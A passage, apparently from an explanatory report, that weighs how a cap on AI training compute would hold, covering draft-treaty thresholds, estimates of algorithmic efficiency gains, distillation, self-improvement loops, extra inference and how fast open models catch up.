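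Amodei prefers limits on capability. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would have a qualified agency set thresholds and block the training or use of models that cross them without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no values for the thresholds. However, evaluators can only test a model that at least partly exists. The draft treaty combines both methods, since its technical body could ask for copies of a model during a monitored run and order a pause if the copies showed worrying abilities.

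### What training runs supply

Developers do training runs for several reasons, and a cap would affect each differently. The table gives estimates of how far the work still allowed under the draft treaty's limits, which are among the strictest, would meet each need.

| What training runs supply | What developers could still do | How far the need is met |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capability | Give models tools and more time per problem; use approved, cheaper training methods | Partly, by an uncertain amount |
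| Fresher knowledge | Let models search current documents; retrain them lightly | Mostly |
| Repair of faults | Retrain lightly; add filters and monitoring | Partly |
| Commercial position | Sell access to existing models | Revenue continues, but no company can gain a lead with a larger model |
| Safety research | Test existing models and study how they work inside | Mostly for present models, poorly for future ones |

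A model learns facts during training, so its knowledge goes out of date. A company could give it current documents when it answers a question, which does not count as training because it does not change the model. The company could also retrain an old model with up to 10²³ FLOP, which would take a thousand H100s little more than a day. It would need the inspectors' approval to use more than 10²² FLOP.

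Light retraining can also correct some bad behaviour. But companies have not yet stopped users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, even with no limit on training, so a cap would not be the main obstacle to fixing that problem.

Safety research is harder to judge. Amodei wants developers to use the time gained by slowing down for better operations, alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and testing, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Much of this work needs only existing models. Anthropic has postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). Smaller research runs have continued, so the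 delay is only weak evidence of how a lasting cap would work.

Researchers under a cap could not observe how a much more capable model behaves. They have less need to know while nobody builds one, but they would need to know before lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after alignment researchers have built up a record of success over several years. That record would have to come from models much weaker than the ones the ban had prevented.

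Running, updating and studying existing models is the closest equivalent to maintaining old warheads, and it is technically much easier. A model is a set of stored numbers that does not decay as a warhead does, and its owner can run it in full as often as they like. AI developers therefore face almost no equivalent of the weapons laboratories' hardest task, which was vouching for warheads they could not detonate.

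The world around the model changes. Its users want to know about new events, and attackers find new ways to misuse it. In warhead terms, the margin shrinks because the requirement rises while the model's performance stays the same.

### Who would bear the remaining cost?

A company that stopped large training runs could still earn money by serving customers, a source of income that American stockpile stewardship did not have. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a worked example of a slowdown in which capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, while serving customers takes 51 per cent. The figures are illustrative and describe a slowdown, not a ban, but they show how much activity could continue.

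A ban would instead reduce expected growth. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News, nearly 25 times what Congress provided for stockpile research in the 2026 budget. Investors putting in that much money are paying largely for models that do not yet exist. Chip makers would lose sales of training hardware, and patients and others would wait longer for any benefits from better models. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI.

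The American government alone funded its three weapons laboratories, so it could compensate them for the lost tests with other work. No government could easily compensate AI companies this way, because they would mainly lose possible future profits. Limits on research would also take away the kind of work that helped keep weapons scientists content.

A ban that applied to every company would remove each one's fear of falling behind rivals who keep training. The employees who signed the July statement said this pressure is why no company or country slows down by itself. Companies with the strongest models might even gain, since a newcomer could not legally train a model of the same size. The test ban likewise favours the states with the longest test records, and governments without strong models of their own could object to a training ban much as India objected to the test ban.

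States would keep the option to resume large training runs, because the draft treaty leaves existing chips in place under monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a government that broke the treaty might move too quickly for others to stop it. The United States could resume nuclear testing within three years, which is slow by comparison.

### Nuclear precedents in the AI debate

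Writers on AI governance often refer to nuclear weapons, but mostly to the treaties. Aguirre compares long-term limits on AI with the control of nuclear proliferation, which the pause-button paper also draws on. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for each article of their draft. For the caps on training, they cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet arsenals, and the 1922 naval treaty that made its parties scrap warships. They don't cite the stewardship programme there, although their rule that old models may stay in use raises the same question as stewardship about what a restrained party may keep.

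They also write that an earlier treaty shows that states can accept a certain kind of rule, but not that the rule will work for AI. They think a single superintelligence built anywhere could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, whereas the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though several states acquired nuclear weapons outside it. If they are right, a halt has to hold everywhere, which no nuclear treaty has achieved.

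Others doubt that states would agree at all. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties. Amodei warns that any deal with an authoritarian government must address the risk of secret violations. A large underground explosion shakes the ground far away, but a training run sends out no comparable signal, so inspectors would have to find the chips through sales records, electricity use and informants.

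These objections concern making and policing a treaty, and they would matter less if most states had already decided to stop. Even if everyone obeyed a cap on compute, it would become less effective as training methods improved, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model. A 150-kiloton explosion, by contrast, releases the same energy today as it did in 1974.

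## How much can algorithmic efficiency replace a large training run?

Better training methods would weaken a ban based on operation counts, but it is hard to say how fast. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from less than twofold to sixtyfold. Nearly all of them describe years when developers were also increasing the compute used for each new model, and a ban would stop that increase.

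### Where the gains come from

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) defines algorithmic efficiency as the relation between a compute budget and the performance of the resulting model. When efficiency improves, developers can reach the same performance with fewer operations (the access effect) or better performance with the same number (the performance effect). Under a cap on training compute, the access effect lets developers legally reach capabilities that once required a run above the cap, and the performance effect improves the best model that anyone may legally train.

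Some gains come from a model's architecture, the layout of its calculations. The biggest recent change was the Transformer, a 2017 design that replaced an older one called the LSTM. Other gains come from the training method. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study found that developers should increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion, whereas earlier advice had favoured increasing size more.

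Some efficiency gains come from using hardware better. The FlashAttention technique lets chips do the same calculation in less time, but it does not reduce the number of operations, so it would not help a developer stay under a cap counted in FLOP. A group secretly training a model on the sixteen chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could use it to finish sooner.

Better data may be the largest source of efficiency gains. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experimenters warn that careful filtering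 may matter less for large models, which can learn from poorer text without much harm. A run at the draft treaty's cap would use 100,000 times as much compute as their largest run, so the relative gains from data and recipes could be quite different.

### How fast efficiency has grown

The most widely used estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI, found that among models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The study considered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. With newer data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5 to 64 times.

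Part of the difficulty is finding a test that works for long enough. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI, become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

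capability = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, an average of 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta used the same methods to train models of several sizes within each generation. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

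That result depends heavily on *k*. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. The first two LLaMA generations give yearly gains of a factor of 5 and 4, and the third gives 20, which Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their estimates range from 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line for each level of capability, through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines implies a 16-fold yearly gain, and a subjectively weighted average gives 60-fold. MIRI forecast a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

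These figures are for catching up with a known level of capability, which is easier than reaching a new one. The follower knows that the goal can be reached and can often use distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their sixfold estimate. Readers of MIRI's post added that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, which makes recent models look better than they are. Many recent models also work longer on each question, so part of the apparent reduction in training compute is offset by the extra compute needed to run them.

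The measured gain also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier study that found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. An easier target would have shown a smaller gain, because early developers could reach it just by using more compute. With a hard enough target, nearly all the progress seems to come from better methods.

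Estimates of algorithmic progress can be absurd when they compare models released close together. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold a year. The example comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Ho, who also acknowledges weaknesses in his own work. His 2024 estimate assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

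Several estimates are around threefold or fourfold, but the agreement is misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares the 2024 figure with a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a third estimate of threefold. It argues that the threefold estimate describes the cost of running models, not training them, and that the other two are misleading for separate reasons.

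Ho's latest best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves about tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He finds this hard to reconcile with the visible changes in models. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs, but tenfold a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between them. He suspects that much of the difference comes from better data and from methods that help more at larger scale.

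Two estimates based on new experiments are lower than those based on records of past models. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment found a combined gain of 1.57 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. Both studies used small models and left out some kinds of improvement, so these figures are probably too low for the largest models.

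### How long a cap would hold

Suppose that a capability now takes *C* FLOP to train, that the cap is *K*, and that efficiency grows *g*-fold each year. After *t* years the capability takes *C*/*g*ᵗ FLOP. It falls under the cap when that equals *K*, so:

*t* = ln(*C* / *K*) / ln(*g*)

The table applies this to a capability that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and the Sanders bill's cap of 10²⁵. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ would allow a training run of that size from the first day.

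| Source of the rate | What the rate describes | Gain per year | Years until under 10²⁴ | Years until under 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models with public recipes and data | 1.57 | 13.8 | 8.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from experiments | 2.1 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
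| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with a known level | 16 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with a known level | 60 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Because the formula is logarithmic, a much lower cap holds for only a little longer. Lowering the cap tenfold adds 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about seven months if it improves sixtyfold. Errors in *g* matter more than errors in *C*. If the capability took twice as much compute as estimated, the cap would hold for only about eight months longer at the threefold rate.

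The catch-up rates are the natural choice for a capability that some company has already demonstrated, provided that developers may still learn from the stronger model. The slower rates suit a capability that nobody has reached, but *C* is then itself a guess, so the formula gives a rough estimate at best.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, with their average *k*, cutting training compute from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the cap of 10²⁴ would lower capability by about 1.04 units, roughly the gap between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5. Better methods add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, so developers would recover the loss in about three and a half years. The best models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year in total. On these figures, developers with fixed compute would still advance at about half the usual speed.

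These estimates assume that *g* stays constant over time, is the same for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP as for one 500 times larger, and isn't changed by the ban. The last assumption is the most doubtful. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and researchers who improved training methods were using some of that growth. If the ban halved the logarithmic rate, each period in the table would double, and the 3.5 years at a sixfold rate would become seven.

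### Would progress survive a cap on compute?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how much compute researchers had needed to invent the methods now in use. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware.

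Most of the 36 algorithmic advances needed little compute. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine needed almost none, mainly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Either a limit set at GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half the list. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

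The draft treaty's cap on training runs, without its limits on research, would have blocked none of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list. The one that used the most compute, a method for predicting several words at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the cap of 10²⁴. Barnett also counted all the experiments in a paper together, while the draft limits each run separately.

However, among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the total compute used to develop each one grew about 2.5 times a year. If that trend continued, the typical one would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Two thirds of the whole list fall below the draft's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, above which a developer needs permission, but seven of the eight innovations dated 2024 used more than that in total.

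The figures could be too low or too high. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and the first paper on a method often leaves out the larger trials that later persuade companies to use it. Barnett also could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But researchers with less compute would probably waste less of it. Barnett works at MIRI, and his result supports the draft treaty's limits on research, but he publishes the full list, so anyone can check it.

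A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues the opposite, that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared if compute had stayed as expensive as it was. According to the commenter, researchers find these ideas by trial and error, which they then leave out of their papers. Barnett's method cannot detect this trial and error because it counts only what researchers reported.

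Gundlach and colleagues' measurements bear on whether a method's value depends on the size of the run. They trained small models and removed one modern improvement at a time. Together, the improvements, including the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, far less than the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study led by Ho had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The improvements also overlapped, since multiplying their separate effects would have given a factor of 21.7.

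The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. It was about 8-fold at a modest performance target, 29-fold at a harder one, and 352-fold when extrapolated to the size of notable models in 2023. The Chinchilla rule and smaller improvements brought the total gain to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of that gain, and both help more in larger runs.

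If this is right, part of the measured progress came from using a few old inventions at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but relative to a plain Transformer it stays at about double, whatever the model's size. A ban that stopped the growth in compute would end this source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute, including legal ones, to slow algorithmic progress, perhaps substantially.

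The evidence is thin at the scale that matters. The paper's LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and it extends the trend to about 10²², so a small error in the slope makes a large difference to the total. The paper was revised in 2026, and Ho's review describes an earlier version that gave a total above 20,000-fold, although for somewhat larger runs. Ho also points out that the best models improved over the year before his review with little growth in training compute, and he attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

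The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett looked at what it takes to invent a method, and Gundlach and colleagues at how much the method helps in runs of different sizes. The Transformer is the clearest example, since researchers developed it with very little compute but it helped far more in later, larger runs. Under a cap, researchers could still invent methods like it, but nobody could legally use them in the large runs where they help most. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still let developers keep nearly all the benefit of past inventions, because it is about 77 times the size at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 352-fold gain.

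A cap could even make some research easier. Many methods that work in small trials fail in large ones, and today the largest runs are too expensive to repeat for every idea. Under a cap, the largest legal run would be small enough to repeat often. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a company with 100,000 H100s running at full speed could complete a run of the maximum size in under three hours, and so test several ideas a day. Under a simple cap on runs, AI developers would therefore have the repeatable full-scale test that American weapons designers lost. The draft treaty's controls on runs of that size would prevent much of this testing. Developers would also have less reason to keep so many chips for research if investors stopped funding growth.

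On balance, the evidence suggests that progress would continue under a simple cap, but more slowly than before. The threefold and sixfold rates are therefore better read as upper estimates for new capabilities. The catch-up rates depend much less on growing compute, because followers are reproducing something a larger run has already shown to be possible.

### AI systems that do the research

The amount of research has also grown along with efficiency. Economists and AI forecasters describe the link between them with a single number, the returns to research. According to Ho's review, returns of 1 mean that doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency, and returns of 2 mean that it quadruples efficiency.

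As an invented example, suppose that returns are 1 and that the total of all past research has been tripling every year, which gives the familiar threefold yearly gain in efficiency. A ban then takes effect, and companies keep their research staff but stop expanding it. Efficiency still roughly doubles in the first year, but improves by only about a quarter in the fourth. The 500-fold gain in the table would need 500 times as much research as had been done before the ban, which a fixed staff could not supply in any useful time. If research effort stops growing, the formula for *t* therefore understates how long the cap would hold.

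AI systems that do research could remove this limit. A company can run many copies of a model, and better methods make the copies more capable or cheaper to run, so they can do more research. If the returns to this research are above 1, each round of improvement produces a larger one, and if they are below 1, the process slows down. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1 and are very uncertain.

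Ho thinks these estimates contain two errors in opposite directions. They are based on efficiency growing threefold a year, but he guesses that it grows tenfold, which would raise the estimated returns several times. They also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research, and correcting this would lower the returns. He leans towards thinking that limited compute would slow automated research, though not enough to rule out a runaway acceleration.

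A ban would make the second error matter more, because training compute could not grow at all. Automated researchers would have to rely on methods that work at or below the cap. Cleaning and selecting data may suit them well. The Dwarkesh Podcast article reports AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by training small models on different datasets and comparing the results. Such trials would fit easily under any of the proposed caps. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers cannot keep selecting from a fixed stock forever. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow the acceleration of automated research but not stop it.

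Most of the proposed bans would leave automated researchers running. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so models able to automate AI research could improve training methods quickly through inference alone. He adds that research rules that rely on interviewing scientists would be far less effective against such models. If the ban began before any model could do most of the work of an AI researcher, the cap might hold for years longer than the table suggests. If it began later, the owner of such a model would already have the means to make the cap obsolete, and copies of the model would be hard to find.

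## What can distillation and extra inference deliver under a ban?

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year. Distillation can reduce it much faster, but only for abilities that some model already has. Existing models would stay in use under a ban, so developers could keep training other models on their outputs. They could also run the existing models for longer on each question. How much this would weaken a ban depends on whether these methods only spread today's abilities to more and smaller models or also create new abilities.

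### Training on another model's answers

Distillation starts with a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. A strong model, the teacher, writes an answer to each one, usually with its step-by-step reasoning. Developers then fine-tune the student, usually a smaller pre-trained model, on these answers, and may discard the wrong ones first. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), which measured the energy that distillation uses, ran the teacher once for each set of prompts and reused its answers for students of several sizes.

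A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the student to make the teacher's choices more probable, by reducing this sum over the *n* tokens of each answer:

loss = −[ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ]

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's first token, *p*₂ is the probability it gives to the second, and so on. A token given a probability of 50 per cent adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 99 per cent adds only 0.01.

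The word "distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In the version Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student model learns to match all of the teacher model's probabilities, not just the text the teacher produced. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests "synthetic data" as a better name for today's practice.

The student needs little compute because the teacher's answers show it how to solve the problems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. One pass through that data would therefore take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a student with 32 billion parameters. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴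 FLOP, 5,000 times as much.

That comparison understates what distillation requires, because it leaves out the student's pre-training. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably cuts compute several-fold over the whole process, though it calls the evidence patchy. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of that model's training, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving in tokens.

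### How close students come

Smaller students lose more of the teacher's performance, and the losses are largest on the hardest problems. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for R1 and for students that DeepSeek made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
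|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME. How well a student appears to do therefore depends heavily on the test, and developers can tune a distilled model to well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse than the originals on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, and doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad abilities.

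Distillation also works for agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 examples, using the Chinese model GLM-4.7 as the main teacher. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software, rose from 29.1 to 54.0 per cent. Its average over seven tests rose from 22.8 to 44.8 per cent, though it gained only 3.5 points on one of them, Aider Polyglot.

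In their smaller trials, Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 examples in 160 chip-hours. That is at most about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the draft treaty would allow without permission. If compute grows in proportion to the amount of data and model size, the full experiment took about forty times as much, or 2 × 10²² FLOP, and would need the inspectors' approval.

Long reasoning is hard to copy because small errors add up. According to *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's reasoning drifts away from it step by step until it faces situations its training never covered. A hypothetical student with a 99 per cent chance of staying on the teacher's path at each step would have a 37 per cent chance of still being on it after 100 steps, and less than 1 per cent after 500.

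*Beyond Imitation* (2026) starts from the premise that a correct answer from a strong teacher may be useless to a particular student. In the experiments of *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most students improved, but on some tasks a student did worse than before distillation. *Compress-Distill* (2026) shortened the teacher's reasoning, which cut the training tokens to between 12 and 30 per cent of the original number, but the students always did worse than those trained on the full text.

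Very small models, which can run on a phone, learn some skills from a teacher model much better than others. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) measures how far distillation closed the gap between students with under a billion parameters and their teacher on several aspects of summarising. Distillation closed 92 per cent of the gap in summary length but only 12 per cent in faithfulness to the source.

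### Spreading without advancing

Distillation helps only when the teacher has knowledge the student could not easily learn elsewhere. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student on the same 939,000 examples. The student averaged 51.6 per cent over five tests when trained directly on the examples and 51.5 per cent when distilled from the teacher, which scored 66.4 per cent. With a stronger, more broadly trained teacher, the student gained about 4 points but still scored well below the original teacher.

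If a ban froze the strongest models, ordinary distillation would therefore give more actors access to existing capabilities but do little to improve the best models. It would be somewhat like a nuclear power sharing its test data, which would teach other states a great deal but produce no new test results.

The saving is also a one-time gain. If distillation cuts the compute for a known capability fivefold, that equals about eleven months of algorithmic progress at a sixfold yearly rate, or about a year and a half at a threefold rate. A company could limit the spread by keeping its best model private, but nobody can withdraw models whose parameters are already public.

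### Can a model produce better data than its usual answers?

A student model is limited by its training data, but that data can be better than the teacher's ordinary answers. Developers can let the teacher try each problem many times and keep only the attempts that pass a check. If they train the teacher itself on those attempts, distillation becomes self-improvement. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this works best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where checking takes little effort because a computer can run the code or verify the result.

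*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) measures what such a loop adds. A model made up its own programming problems, tried to solve them, and trained on the solutions accepted by a formal verifier, a program that proves code correct. The table compares one round of 4,000 problems with five rounds totaling 4,000. It gives the share of test problems solved with one, five or ten attempts at each.

| Attempts per problem | After one round | After five rounds |
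|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 46.9% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 62.9% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 66.7% |

Further rounds added 19 points to the score for a single attempt but only 7 points when the model had ten attempts. Most of the improvement came from reliably solving problems that the model could already solve occasionally. The 7-point gain suggests that it also solved some problems it could not solve before.

*OptProver* (2026), a project on proving mathematical theorems by computer, suggests a similar limit. It also alternated between searching for proofs and training on them, and the gains shrank with each round because mostly hard problems remained. Such a loop can train only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

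Researchers disagree about whether the checking is necessary. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, found that six models became better at programming after training on their own unchecked answers. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training on unchecked answers can make a model worse, while training on answers that passed the model's own strict checks improved it in several fields. Both findings may be right, because the Apple result covers only programming and depends on particular settings for sampling the answers.

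A student can also outperform a separate teacher, but the evidence is thinner. *Ask to Distill* (2026) trained a model to write questions suited to a particular teacher and student. The student scored roughly 35 per cent on a programming test, against the teacher's 33.7, but a lead of about one point on one test could easily be chance.

These results, mainly from tests of programming and mathematical proof, show that a model can exceed its usual performance by learning from its own best outputs. None of them shows a gain as large as a whole model generation.

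### Fine-tuning beyond copying

Developers can fine-tune a model on any data, not only on a teacher's answers. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, shows how quickly the gains from ordinary fine-tuning diminish. Tripling one model's fine-tuning data, from 33 billion to 100 billion tokens, raised its SWE-bench Verified score only from 57.1 to 59.7 per cent, and the team judged the larger amount close to the limit of what was useful.

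The team then added "midtraining", a stage before fine-tuning in which the model trains on whole software projects, records of changes and some agent transcripts. Training on 500 billion tokens of this data raised the score on the same test from 60.7 to 64.5 per cent, with most of the gain coming in the first 100 billion. In an earlier trial, leaving out the agent transcripts, which made up about a tenth of the data, removed most of the benefit.

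A larger NVIDIA model, with 12 billion active parameters, received 280 billion tokens of midtraining and 100 billion of fine-tuning. That comes to about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the six-operations rule, which is within the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ for further training of old models. Midtraining raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, from 11.7 to 15.7 per cent. The gain is useful but much smaller than the one Raoof and colleagues got by giving agent training to a model that had received little of it.

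Practitioners attribute the largest gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a practitioner at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a way to start a model off before that stage. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the same point in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* and expects distillation to matter less as companies expand reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues write that very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. This method also needs a way to check results, so it can replace a larger training run in much the same areas where self-improvement works.

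### More inference on a fixed model

Developers can improve results without any training by letting a model attempt a problem several times. Singhal and colleagues report how often at least one of several attempts succeeded for a model without midtraining. The last column of the table shows the share of tasks that *k* attempts would have solved, 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, if every attempt at every task had the same chance *p* of success.

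| Test | One attempt | Several attempts | Same chance on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7% | 72.2% (3 attempts) | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8% | 72.3% (3 attempts) | 91.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0% | 41.5% (3 attempts) | 68.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 22.6% | 43.8% (8 attempts) | 87.1% |

Eight attempts almost doubled the score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. But the results fall far short of the last column because the model fails at some tasks nearly every time. Extra attempts help mainly with tasks that the model can sometimes do.

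The figures also hold only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Without a reliable check, the model or its user has to choose among the attempts, and the gain shrinks. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) examines when an imperfect choice is good enough, which depends on how often the attempts include a good one and how well the selection picks it out.

A model can also build on its attempts instead of choosing among them. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) had a model write several drafts at once, summarise them and write a better version from the summary. On mathematics problems this beat one long chain of reasoning that took about as much time, though it used more compute in total. *InftyThink+* (2026) had a model reason in rounds, with a summary after each, and found that the first few rounds brought most of the gain. Reinforcement learning raised the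 model's accuracy in every round and let it benefit from more rounds, so light retraining and extra inference reinforce each other.

Training uses compute once, but extra inference uses more for every question. Inference is therefore a good substitute for further training when there are a few valuable problems to solve, but a poor one when serving millions of customers, unless developers use the better answers to retrain the model. Barnett warns that inference could raise capabilities to a dangerous level without any large training run. He adds that if this takes a great deal of compute, it could happen only in large data centres, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

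### How fast capability spreads

Open models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best private ones. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a test of assembling furniture from photographs, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that the newer Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

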